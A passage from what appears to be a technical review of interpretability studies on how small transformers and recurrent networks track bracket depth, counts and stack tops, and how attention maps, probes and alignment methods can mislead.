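The nonzero coordinates list the unclosed brackets. The head outputs these sums divided by the number of positions, and layer normalisation removes the effect of the division. The feed-forward network then looks up the coordinate for the current depth. In the fourth row, the depth is 2 and the bracket recorded there is `(`, so the next closing bracket must be `)`. The network has therefore retrieved the top of the stack using uniform attention.

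The first layer can use uniform attention too, since it only has to compute depth. The construction needs no position encodings, but it needs a start symbol. Without one, uniform attention would produce the same average for a prefix and the same prefix written twice. Wen and colleagues also trained networks with attention fixed to uniform, and these reached more than 99% accuracy.

### What the proof assumes

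The restriction on the first layer matters most. If its output contains only type and depth, two `[` at the same depth have identical vectors, and the head must give them equal weight even if one has been closed and the other has not. Such a network cannot use the lookup described by Yao and colleagues, which picks the latest bracket at the right depth, so it can neutralise closed brackets only by cancellation. If the first layer also passes on positions, the proof that the pairs must cancel no longer applies. A less restricted network can still use the same constructions, because it can ignore the extra information. Wen and colleagues use this reasoning to extend their conclusion to wider and deeper transformers.

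The feed-forward network also has to be powerful. The one in the proof has six layers, compared with two in ordinary transformers, and its width grows with the square of both the number of bracket types and the maximum depth. If the feed-forward network cannot decode the average, the attention head has to do more of the selecting.

The position of the normalisation step also matters. Wen and colleagues normalise the head's output before adding the current symbol's own vector. In the standard GPT order, which they also discuss, the network adds the two before normalising. The head's output is an average that shrinks as the string grows, while the symbol's vector stays the same size, so the information about unclosed brackets fades. The construction then fails for strings of unlimited length, although balance conditions like this one remain necessary.

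Real networks are never perfect at every length, so Wen and colleagues also prove an approximate version. For strings of N symbols, the effect of one matched pair relative to the total contribution of a short reference prefix can be at most a constant divided by N. However, the theorem requires an average loss low enough to guarantee a good prediction on even the rarest prefix. For two bracket types, a maximum depth of 4 and strings of 33 symbols, the loss would have to be below 10^−39. Training can't be expected to achieve this, so experiments are needed to find out whether real networks balance their attention.

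### What training produces

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head transformers on Dyck-(2, 4) strings of fewer than 28 symbols. All of them predicted the type of the closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy on strings like those in training. Their second-layer attention mostly did not follow the top of the stack, and it varied between networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

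The researchers compared two networks' attention maps for the same string by squaring the difference in every cell and adding up the results. Averaged over 40 initialisations on the prefix `[[[[]]]](((())))`, this score was 2.20 for networks with position encodings and 2.27 for those without, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated attention maps. When they fixed the first layer to output only type and depth, the score fell to 0.24.

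The theorem shows how much freedom these constrained networks have, but the last figure shows that their attention varied least in practice. The existence of many solutions therefore does not mean that training will find many of them. Still, changing the learning rate or how the first layer encoded type and depth produced visibly different patterns.

The random baseline is also less extreme than it sounds. Random maps spread their weight over many symbols, so two of them differ only moderately. Two heads that each put all their weight on a different symbol differ by 2 in every row, which could add up to about 30 on this prefix. A score near 2.85 therefore does not mean that two networks have nothing in common. Further experiments, on strings of 19 symbols and with a slightly different architecture, produced scores well above the baseline, which was 3.33 there:

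| Language | Layers | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(2, 4) | 2 | 0.05 | 7.72 | – |
| Dyck-(2, 4) | 3 | 0.07 | 5.07 | 24.06 |
| Dyck-(3, 8) | 2 | 0.18 | 7.00 | – |
| Dyck-(3, 8) | 3 | 0.15 | 6.28 | 25.45 |

First-layer attention was close to uniform in every network, as expected if that layer computes depth by averaging. Attention differed between networks in the later layers, which have to use the depth to work out which bracket comes next.

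Networks trained on incomplete strings varied even more on average, scoring 11.92 with position encodings and 14.51 without them. Some attended mainly to the current symbol and others mainly to the beginning of the string.

These results do not directly contradict those of Ebrahimi and colleagues, who required only one of four heads to attend to the right bracket. Wen and colleagues used one head, and their score measures how much networks differ from each other, not how far each is from a stack. The number of bracket types may also matter. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, attention to the top of the stack was mostly stable across initialisations on Dyck-(20, 10), although one network attended to it in the first layer instead of the second. The uniform-attention method needs one coordinate for each combination of type and depth, which means 8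 for Dyck-(2, 4) and 200 for Dyck-(20, 10), but the networks trained on Dyck-(20, 10) had at most 64 units per position.

Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, found a similar trade-off on a different task. Their one-layer networks read strings of ten letters from an alphabet of 32 and reported how often each letter occurred. If attention compares the letters, the feed-forward network needs only one hidden unit to read off the count. If attention instead mixes all the letters evenly, the feed-forward network has to pick out the right one, which takes at least 32 hidden units. With a start symbol, a trained network with two hidden units reached 99.9% accuracy by comparing letters. With ordinary softmax attention and no start symbol, networks came close to 100% only once they had about 32 hidden units. The size of the feed-forward network and the presence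 of a start symbol can therefore affect how much of the task is visible in the attention map.

### Training for balance

The networks in the Dyck-(2, 4) experiments did much worse on prefixes of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times the training length. Among networks with the constrained first layer, those that violated the balance condition more strongly tended to be less accurate at these lengths.

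Wen and colleagues then placed up to four nested pairs of brackets in front of a string and added a penalty to the training loss for any change in the network's predictions on the original string. Since the added brackets are all closed, the correct predictions stay the same. The penalty reduced the violations and improved accuracy on the long prefixes.

This supports the idea that closed brackets interfere with predictions on long strings, but it is weaker evidence for the balance condition. The penalty acts on the network's outputs, so any mechanism that ignores closed brackets would lower it. When the researchers repeated the experiment on incomplete strings, violations of the balance condition no longer predicted accuracy on long strings, yet the penalty still helped.

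### Clear patterns and single weight matrices

An attention map that looks meaningful can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to copy Dyck strings, a task that needs no information from other positions because the residual connection already carries each symbol to the output. The transformer reached more than 90% accuracy, and its head appeared to attend only to closing brackets, which could be mistaken for evidence that it had learned something about nesting.

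Another theorem concerns a large transformer with random weights, about four times as deep as some target transformer and somewhat wider. With high probability, one can approximate the target just by pruning the large network, which means setting some of its weights to zero. Many of the large network's layers only have to pass their input along, and these layers can be anywhere. Therefore, for any single weight matrix, one can prune the large network into two transformers that compute different functions but are identical in that matrix, so inspecting the matrix alone cannot distinguish them.

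In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), transformers learned to check balanced parentheses when training changed only their input and output embeddings and left all the internal weights random. The internal matrices of such a network, viewed on their own, contain no trace of the task.

### Does analysing the whole circuit help?

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that examining a particular network's parts together may still reveal how it works. In the uniform-attention network, the attention map is uninformative, but the value vectors show that matched brackets cancel, and the feed-forward weights show how the network decodes what is left. Networks with different attention maps may also use the same algorithm. Every network that satisfies the proof's balance condition cancels matched brackets and decodes the remainder, however it distributes its attention.

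Research on language models suggests that circuits, too, can look different but work the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) automatically extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a sequence-copying task, varying only how common the words were. The circuits had different connections, but circuits found with rare words also worked on common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to recover at least 99% of a circuit's performance.

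The opposite problem, in which one network fits several explanations, is harder to avoid. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) enumerates the possible explanations of very small feed-forward networks that compute logical functions. Several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and several algorithms passed the tests of causal abstraction. Analysing a whole circuit gives much more information than an attention map, but it does not guarantee a unique explanation.

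A detailed analysis of one network may also not apply to a retrained one. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) analyses a two-layer transformer that reads strings with three bracket types and reports the depth and whether the string is still legal. One first-layer head averages almost uniformly to compute depth, and another matches bracket types. McCann then trained four more networks with the same input and output weights. They behaved almost identically, but the effects of removing each of ten components correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 between the original and the others.

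The networks' activations were much more alike than this suggests. A sparse autoencoder, which describes activations as combinations of learned directions, failed completely when McCann moved it from one network to another. After a single rotation of the activations, it worked almost as well as it had on the original network. So the networks seem to hold much the same information in different coordinates. The task partly explains this overlap, since any network that reports the depth at every position has to represent it.

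In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) found a comparable pattern in transformers trained on ordinary text. They trained small models 50 times each and matched every head to the most similar head in the same layer of the other copies. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the end. The activations passed between layers varied less between copies than the heads did. Weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, made the heads of deeper models more consistent with almost no change in performance. Some of the variation therefore depends on the training method as well as the task.

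Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two networks use different algorithms or only look different, without interpreting either one. They create variants of each network that should preserve its algorithm, then check whether activations differ more between the two networks than between variants of the same network. They tried the test on transformers built to check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, using four algorithms based on sorting and two based on counting. The average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The same test could help determine whether the varied attention patterns on Dyck-(2, 4) come from one algorithm or several.

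## Interventions that test whether depth, counts and the top of the stack are used

Weiss and colleagues' plots of LSTM cells suggest that the networks count, but only an intervention can show whether their answers depend on the count. The count is easy to change if a single unit holds it. In most trained networks, though, it is spread across many units that also carry other information, so the experimenter has to find it first.

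### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search finds a variable by looking for directions instead of units. Suppose two units jointly hold a count c and a variable p, which is 0 while the network counts up and 1 while it counts down:

- unit 1 = (p + c)/√2
- unit 2 = (p − c)/√2

In one run the count c is 2 and p is 0, and in another c is 5 and p is 1. Copying unit 1 from the second run into the first sets c to 4 and p to 2, a value p never takes in normal runs. If the experimenter first rotates the coordinates by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are c and p. Copying only c and rotating back then sets c to 5 and leaves p at 0.

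In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so gradient descent has to find it. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, write the swap as

h(new) = Q⁻¹ · (D·Q·h(source) + (1 − D)·Q·h(base)),

where Q is the rotation and D picks out the coordinates that should hold the variable. Training adjusts Q, but not the network's own weights, until the network's outputs after each swap match what the hypothesised algorithm would produce after the same change. The result is an interchange intervention accuracy, measured on new swaps.

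### A count that rises and then falls

Grant and colleagues applied the method to a task much like a^n b^n. Each sequence shows between 1 and 20 items, then a trigger symbol, after which the network has to produce the same number of responses and an end marker. They analysed only networks that were more than 99% accurate, and compared them with three programs:

- The up-down program has one counter, which rises on each item and falls on each response. It stops at zero.
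- The up-up program has one counter for items and another for responses. It stops when they are equal.
- The recomputing program has no running counter. At every step it gives each earlier item a value of +1 and each response −1, and adds them all up again.

A swap should have different effects under the first two programs. Suppose the base run has had one item and one response, so it is about to end, and the source run has had three items and no responses. Copying the up-down counter from the source run sets it to 3, so the network should make three more responses. Copying the up-up program's item counter also sets it to 3, but the network has already made one response, so it should make only two more.

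A swap counted as successful only if the network then got every remaining response and the end marker right. The table shows the scores for GRUs and LSTMs with 128 units. In the harder version of the task, items and responses are the same symbol.

| Network | Items and responses | Up-down counter | Up-up item counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | different symbols | 94.6% | 48.1% |
| LSTM | different symbols | 99.3% | 54.2% |
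| GRU | same symbol | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| LSTM | same symbol | 95.8% | 86.0% |

With different symbols, both kinds of network clearly have a single count that controls how many responses follow. This is much better evidence than the earlier plots. Grant and colleagues also showed that plots can mislead. In an LSTM with 20 units, two units closely followed the count, but copying both between runs succeeded only 39.9% of the time, and the failures showed no consistent pattern.

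These scores do not settle whether the networks represent the count with a counter or with a separate state for each number up to 20, because the experimenters swapped blocks of 16 or 64 coordinates, and a block of that size can store 20 numbers in any arrangement. A more informative test used a more flexible kind of map and swapped just one coordinate, which still worked 94.4% of the time in GRUs and 92.4% in LSTMs. In the 20-unit LSTM, the values along this coordinate moved in roughly equal steps, as expected of a counter.

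In a GRU, swaps failed more often with large counts or counts that were far apart. Grant and colleagues call such count variables "graded". But both the network and the rotation were trained on small counts more often than large ones, so the imprecision could come from either.

The GRUs that used one symbol for everything behaved differently. A plot of one network's states showed them moving along a line as items appeared, jumping back to the start of a parallel line at the trigger, then moving in the same direction again at a speed that depended on the number of items. Grant and colleagues wrote a fourth program to imitate this, in which each response covers a fixed fraction of the total distance to be travelled after the trigger, such as a fifth for five items. It scored only 58.1%, so it is at best a rough description.

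### Transformers that count again at every step

The transformers had two layers with one head each, and their scores were almost the reverse. Without position encodings, swaps of the up-down counter succeeded 11.1% of the time, while swaps of the values +1 and −1 in the recomputing program succeeded 88.2%. With rotary encodings, which represent relative position, the rates were 12.7% and 80.0%.

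The lower score with rotary encodings suggests that these networks partly relied on position, since the number of items can be worked out from the trigger's position. Grant and colleagues therefore trained other networks on sequences with meaningless symbols scattered among the items, so that position no longer determined the count. The score for the recomputing program rose to 93.5%.

They also replaced the first layer's whole output vector at the latest response with the corresponding vector from another run. In a two-layer network, this vector is the only place where one position could store a running count for the next to use. After the replacement, the network continued as in the original run 96.4% of the time. If it had carried a count forward, its later behaviour should have followed the other run.

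Grant and colleagues prove that if each position can obtain its count only by updating the count at the previous position, the count can advance by just one position per layer, so a sequence of t steps needs t layers. The proof excludes only this step-by-step updating, not the shortcuts of Liu and colleagues, which need far fewer layers because they combine whole blocks of symbols.

In the last test, Grant and colleagues altered the average itself by adding the contribution of an extra item or response to the attention calculation of a one-layer network without position encodings. If the weights are equal and each item has a value of +1 and each response −1, three items and one response average (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Adding a second response to the calculation lowers the average to (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2, so the network should stop one response sooner. On a simplified version of the task, such changes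 moved the end marker as predicted every time. Bhattamishra and colleagues had found similar averages in networks trained on bracket matching but had not altered them.

### Reading and removing depth in Shuffle-k

In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) trained one-layer transformers with four heads on next-symbol-set prediction for Dyck-1, Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6. For each bracket type, they then trained a probe to read its depth from the network's final state. Even linear probes were accurate.

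Tiwari and colleagues trained control probes on randomised depths to check that their original probes were not just memorising the data. The difference in accuracy between the original and control probes, called selectivity, was 48.8% for Dyck-1 and 68.7%, 83.6% and 85.8% for one bracket type each in Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6. They suggest that the probes do better with more bracket types because each type's depth then changes less often.

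A simpler explanation may be that a probe can do fairly well by guessing the most common depth, since each type's depth is usually small when a string has six types and at most 50 symbols. The control does not seem to correct for this. A selectivity of 85.8% means the control probe was right at most 14.2% of the time, probably less often than if it had always guessed the most common depth.

Tiwari and colleagues call their findings stack-like, but each of their stacks holds only one kind of bracket, so it is equivalent to a counter. A depth probe does not test whether a network records the order of the open brackets. Tiwari and colleagues also state that their probes give no evidence that the networks use the depth.

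Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, tested this by removing depth from similar networks. A linear probe has a weight vector for each possible depth. Singh used a standard matrix decomposition to find the single direction w that accounts for as much of these vectors as possible, and removed it from the final state h:

h(new) = h − α(w·h)w.

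The value of α sets how much of the direction is removed, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. As α rose in a network trained on Shuffle-6, the share of strings with no errors fell to almost zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Accuracy on individual predictions fell less, because one mistake is enough to make a whole string count as wrong. If 90% of predictions are right and errors are independent, only about 7% of strings with 25 predictions are free of errors.

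Singh concludes that the depth representation is necessary for the network's performance. However, the comparison with random directions is a weaker test than it seems, because a random direction in a 64-dimensional state usually contains only a small part of the vector, so removing it changes little. A fairer control would remove a direction that is unrelated to depth but along which the states vary just as much.

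### Removing depth and blocking attention in Dyck-k

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* reports what looks like the opposite result. Besides their two-layer transformers for Dyck-(20, 10), the researchers trained others on four harder languages, which had up to 40 bracket types and maximum depths of up to 18. Their main measure was again accuracy on bracket pairs at least ten positions apart.

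Linear probes recovered depth only roughly from the state after the second layer. On Dyck-(20, 10), the correlation between predicted and true depth was 0.67 on ordinary strings, 0.38 on deeper strings and 0.18 on longer ones. Removing the depth direction did not lower accuracy on the harder languages.

The researchers also trained probes for distance, meaning the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that the nesting defines. These probes use several directions, so the researchers could remove more and more of them and compare the effect with removing equally many random ones:

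| Directions removed | Drop in accuracy, distance directions | Drop in accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

The first few directions were remarkably harmless. Whatever the output layer needs to choose a bracket, it is mostly somewhere else.

In the second layer, at least 98% of the attention from closing brackets goes to the top of the stack. When the researchers blocked this link, long-distance accuracy on the harder languages fell by 0.967, compared with 0.014 when they blocked a random link. A random link carries hardly any attention, so blocking one was unlikely to matter much. Even without that comparison, the 0.967 drop shows that the network gets the bracket type through the link to the top of the stack and has no effective backup.

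Activation patching located the same step. The researchers changed the type of an opening bracket so that the network predicted the wrong closing bracket, then restored the original activations at the position making the prediction. Restoring them before the second layer's attention never corrected the prediction, which means that the position does not yet have the bracket type when it enters that attention. Restoring them afterwards always corrected it, but the researchers note that this was guaranteed, because everything that follows depends only on the restored state.

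They found a similar pattern in small transformers trained on template sentences in which a verb must agree with a distant subject. Blocking the link from verb to subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four networks. The fourth also used the first layer, and failed only when the researchers blocked the link in both layers.

### Why removing depth had opposite effects

The two studies asked different things of their networks:

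| | Shuffle-6 | Dyck-(20, 10) and harder languages |
|---|---|---|
| What the accuracy score depends on | which of six depths are zero | which bracket type must close next |
| Where the probe read depth | after the only layer | after the second and last layer |
| Effect of removing the depth direction | hardly any string entirely right | no loss on the harder languages |

In Shuffle-6, an opening bracket is always legal, and a closing bracket is legal exactly when the depth of its type is above zero. The output layer therefore has to distinguish zero from positive depth for each of the six types. Because the layer is linear, it needs directions in the final state that separate the two cases. A depth probe is likely to find nearly the same directions, since much of its task is to distinguish depth 0 from depth 1. Removing the probe's directions would then remove most of the information the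 output layer needs to predict which closing brackets are legal.

Singh's result is therefore roughly what we would expect from any accurate network with this output layer, however it computed the answers. The experiment changed only the state entering the output layer and did not rerun any of the transformer, so it could not show how the network computes depth. It also could not show whether the network uses the difference between depths 2 and 3. Testing that would require erasing the differences between positive depths while preserving the difference between zero and positive depths.

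In Dyck-k, the final state has to contain the bracket type, which attention has already retrieved. Depth may have helped direct that attention, but it is no longer needed to predict the type. The output layer still needs information about whether the depth is zero or at its maximum, but the accuracy score covered only the types of closing brackets, so it could not detect mistakes about either.

A small effect is also weak evidence that a network does not use a variable. The researchers trained another probe on the same kind of state, and it identified the type of the bracket on top of the stack every time. Removing the probe's direction did far less damage than blocking the attention link. But the output layer must get the type from the final state, which is its only input. With 20 or more types, the information is presumably spread across many directions, so removing one leaves most of it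 intact.

An appendix to the Dyck study offers some evidence that depth or distance matters earlier in the computation. The researchers removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys of the second layer. Attention to the top of the stack fell by 0.778 when they removed 8 directions, 0.816 with 16 and 0.890 with 32. Removing them from only the queries or only the keys also had a strong effect. Attention also fell when the researchers kept only these directions, so the directions are necessary but not sufficient.

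This fits the lookup that Yao and colleagues constructed, in which a query for the current depth finds the latest opening bracket at the same depth. But a linear depth probe has only one direction, so most of the 8 to 32 directions presumably came from the distance probe. The researchers also reported no comparison with random directions for queries and keys, even though random directions had done a lot of damage elsewhere in the network.

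A better test would still be to replace the depth code and see whether attention moves to another bracket. The experiments so far establish that these networks read the top of the stack, but not that they push or pop anything, because both a stack machine and a depth lookup would read the top.

### Translations that fit too much

Sutter and colleagues' theorem that an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm also applies to counts and depth. The theorem assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer. The activations then identify the whole input, and a sufficiently complicated map can compute any variable from them, including a depth that the network never computes. The theorem also assumes that each layer has some activations that lead to each possible output, so the map can always use a state that produces the answer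 the algorithm requires.

Flexible maps can also hide differences between layers that simpler maps reveal. Sutter and colleagues gave a small network two pairs of objects and trained it to output "true" if the objects were identical in both pairs or different in both. With rotations, the match between network and algorithm was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which suggests that the relevant variables are in the earlier layers. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the computation happens.

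Even a linear map can be flexible enough to fit two different programs to the same network. Grant and colleagues replaced their rotations with linear maps that may also stretch and skew the space. In the GRUs that used the same symbol for items and responses, which had matched neither program under rotations, the score for the up-down counter rose from 37.0% to 99.1%, and the score for the up-up item counter rose from 25.0% to 97.4%. We therefore cannot tell from the scores which program the network uses. Both probably fit because the first program's count is the difference between the second program's two counts, and a linear map can easily convert one description into the other. The maps fit the fourth program less well, reaching 89.4% on these GRUs and 72.2% on those that had separate symbols for items and responses.

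In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) identify another problem with linear maps, which can join a direction that distinguishes inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. In a made-up example with brackets, a network's state has two coordinates, x and y. The x coordinate is −1 if the string began with a round bracket and +1 if it began with a square one, and nothing later in the network uses it. The network treats a closing bracket as legal whenever y is positive. After `()` the state is (−1, −1), and after `[]` it is (1, −1).

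Suppose an alignment map takes x + y as its variable and makes any change to that variable by adjusting y. Copying the variable from `[]` into `()` raises it from −2 to 0, so y rises to 1 and the network wrongly treats a closing bracket as legal. This makes the type of the first bracket appear to control the prediction, although x normally has no effect on it. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction. At 45 degrees, it would raise y only to 0, the borderline, but it would change the prediction if x separated the two kinds of string more widely.

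This can happen in real language models. The researchers made it appear that a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model chooses between "is" and "are" according to the subject's gender, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found an apparent variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition. Changing it altered the sums as expected, but removing the two coordinates reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model evidently made little use of them for addition. The researchers recommend also checking the geometry. In the spurious cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output, whereas for ordinary subject-verb agreement the two could be aligned.

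The up-down counter in recurrent networks is harder to explain away in this way. The theorem in *Parasite Features* concerns variables with two values, and its version for rotations needs stricter assumptions. Grant and colleagues used rotations, and after each swap the network had to produce the right number of responses, for counts up to 20 and over many further steps. An unrelated direction that could cause all this would behave very much like a count. Still, they did not report removing the count's coordinates to test whether the network could do the task without them.

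Geiger and colleagues respond to the 2025 theorem by separating implementation from explanation. They accept that a network implements any algorithm for which a suitable translation exists, however contrived, because the translation lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations. A contrived translation is unlikely to do this, because it has little to do with how the network processes new inputs.

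Results from Sutter and colleagues support this reply. In their experiments on language models, a non-linear map that fitted the training examples failed when the test sentences contained new names. Researchers could apply the same test to counts and depth by fitting a map on small values and using it to swap larger ones. Grant and colleagues fitted and tested their maps on the same range, from 1 to 20, so it is not yet clear whether the directions they found would work beyond it.

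## Predicting behaviour on longer and unfamiliar strings

A hypothesis about a network's mechanism is most useful if it predicts what the network will do with strings unlike those in its training data. The drifting-counter account of LSTMs, for example, predicts earlier failures on more deeply nested strings. For transformers, Wen and colleagues improved accuracy on long prefixes by penalising interference from closed brackets. But transformers that are equally accurate on familiar strings can follow entirely different rules on unfamiliar ones.

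### Two rules that fit the same data

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of up to 40 parentheses. Half of the training strings were properly nested, and the other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could label every training string correctly with either of two rules. The equal-count rule accepts a string if the two totals match. The nesting rule also requires that closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones at any point, reading left to right.

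To find out which rule each network had learned, the researchers tested it on 1,000 strings that have as many opening as closing brackets but are improperly nested, such as `())(()`. A network that follows the equal-count rule would accept all of these strings, and one that follows the nesting rule would reject them all. Each network's score is the share of the strings it rejects.

The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay. The researchers trained each combination 15 times, with five sets of starting weights and three orderings of the data. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind as those in its training data.

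The networks fell into three clusters based on their outputs on the test strings. One cluster accepted almost every string, as the equal-count rule requires, and another rejected most of them, as the nesting rule requires. The 12 networks in the third cluster accepted strings that began with `(` and rejected those that began with `)`, and so scored about 55%. They cannot have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the unbalanced ones.

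All 12 networks had one layer and were trained without weight decay. Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learn to suppress it on familiar strings but not on others. Many one-layer networks did seem to go through a phase of following this rule, and the phase never lasted to the end of training in networks trained with weight decay.

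The number of layers had a large effect:

| Layers | Networks that rejected no test strings | Networks that rejected at least 90% | Rule that weight decay favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 of 90 | 0 of 90 | equal count |
| 2 | 0 of 90 | 15 of 90 | nesting |
| 3 | 5 of 90 | 13 of 90 | equal count |

Only three networks rejected every test string, so most networks in the nesting cluster just approximated that rule. One-layer networks probably never learned it because checking for negative depths takes two steps, as in the two-layer Dyck-1 recogniser that Yang and colleagues describe.

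The rule that weight decay favoured here depended on the number of layers, although researchers often say that weight decay favours simple solutions. Changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data could also shift the score by more than 90 percentage points. LSTMs trained on the same data were more consistent, and each rejected over 60% of the test strings.

### Attention heads that track depth

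Li and colleagues then tried to predict each transformer's rule from its attention on familiar strings. Each transformer gives its answer at an end marker, so they examined how strongly that marker attends to each parenthesis.

A head tracks depth on a string if its attention weights at positions with negative depth are all higher, or all lower, than its weights at every other position. In `())(()`, the depths are 1, 0, −1, 0, 1 and 0, so the head must give the third symbol either the most attention or the least. The researchers call a head hierarchical if it tracks depth on at least 80% of the strings that contain both negative and non-negative depths.

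Almost all hierarchical heads were one of two types. A negative-depth detector always gives more attention to positions with negative depth. A sign-matching head does so only if the string ends at a negative depth, and otherwise gives more attention to positions with non-negative depth. Among networks with hierarchical heads on familiar strings, 81% had only sign-matching heads, 9% had only negative-depth detectors, and 8% had both. None of these heads were in the first layer.

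Networks with at least one hierarchical head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the test strings, and this was true of two-layer and three-layer networks separately. It also held among networks with the same number of layers and the same weight decay, wherever their scores varied widely. In those groups, the median network without a hierarchical head scored no higher than the bottom quarter of those with one. The heads therefore predicted behaviour better than the training settings alone.

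To see whether the networks needed these attention patterns, the researchers made every head attend evenly to all earlier positions. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.5% on average, but many networks changed their answers on the test strings. Networks with negative-depth detectors rejected fewer of these strings, as expected if those heads support the nesting rule. Rejections increased in networks with sign-matching heads, so the attention patterns of those heads had been making the networks less likely to follow the rule. Changing one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions.

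The test strings all end at depth zero, so a sign-matching head gives less attention to the negative depths, which are the only evidence that the nesting is wrong. Spreading attention evenly gives these positions more weight, which may be why flattening helped. The pattern can still be a good indicator that a network follows the nesting rule, because a head can track depth only if an earlier layer supplies the depth, which the nesting rule also needs. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are either a by-product of learning the rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

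However, the harmful effect appeared only when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the test strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as anyone predicting in advance would have to, flattening attention tended to lower the score for both types. A quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings became negative-depth detectors on the test strings. The heads useful for prediction may therefore support the nesting rule more often than the main result suggests.

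### Prediction and causal explanation

Li and colleagues defend their approach by appealing to instrumentalism, the view that a scientific theory should predict observations and need not describe what is really there. They compare their approach to twin studies, in which geneticists draw conclusions from correlations across a population without editing any genes. On this view, depth-tracking attention is informative if it indicates which rule a network follows, whether or not the network uses that attention.

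Under causal abstraction, which is a stricter standard, a head belongs in the explanation only if changing it alters the network's answers as the nesting rule predicts. This excludes heads that work against the rule. The correlation was also found across networks trained in similar ways, so it might not hold for a network with a different architecture or different training data, and it provides no method for making a particular network follow the nesting rule.

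Li and colleagues reply that causal experiments can be misleading too. The effects of flattening attention on familiar strings and on test strings correlated at only 0.24, so an experiment on familiar strings alone would have suggested that attention patterns hardly matter. They suspect that the networks contain backup mechanisms that work only on familiar strings. Counting is an obvious backup, because every unbalanced string in the familiar data also has unequal counts, and a network that loses its nesting check can still get the answer from them. The problem is the choice of strings more than the causal methods, since an ablation can reveal a nesting mechanism only on strings where counting gives the wrong answer.

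### Simplified networks on new strings

Before interpreting a network, researchers often simplify its activations, for example by plotting them in two or three dimensions. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a simplified network still behaves like the original on new kinds of strings.

They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on Dyck-(20, 10). The second head's queries and keys looked much like those in the depth lookup that Yao and colleagues constructed, with the direction of each vector indicating depth and its length indicating position. The researchers then simplified this head in three ways:

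- They kept only the few directions along which the queries and keys varied most, which they found by singular value decomposition.
- They sorted the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They replaced soft attention with hard attention, which they call one-hot attention.

They fitted the directions and the clusters to activations from 1,000 training strings. One-hot attention requires no data.

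The test strings most similar to the training data had familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets, and only the bracket types were new. Other tests used new arrangements or nesting up to depth 20. When a closing bracket was at least ten positions from its partner, the original networks predicted it correctly almost every time in the first two cases and about 75% of the time on the deeper strings.

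A simplified network that kept only four of the 32 dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were still almost perfect. Simplifying the network by clustering produced a similar gap. Anyone judging the network by either simplified version would underestimate how well it generalises.

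When attention went to the wrong depth, it often missed by two levels, so a query for depth 5 might find a bracket at depth 3 or 7. This may be because one of the strongest directions in the queries and keys separates odd depths from even ones, while finer differences in depth account for less of the variation. An eight-dimensional version also failed in many cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. The original may use directions for these depths that hardly vary in the training data, and a method that keeps only the directions with the most variation would discard them.

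One-hot attention closely matched the original on new arrangements but was slightly more accurate on deeper strings. The original sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but gave too much to others. A perfect lookup is therefore a good description of the head, but it leaves out some of the head's mistakes. Similarly, the machines that Omlin and Giles extracted from recurrent networks were more accurate than the networks themselves.

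Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer transformers trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The largest gap involved a head that helps copy earlier words. When they reduced its queries and keys to 16 dimensions, the network's predictions for repeated words matched those of the original network 75% of the time on Java, but as little as 61% on the other languages. More deeply nested Java code produced no noticeable gap, perhaps because the context in real code often reveals the bracket type.

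### RASP and C-RASP

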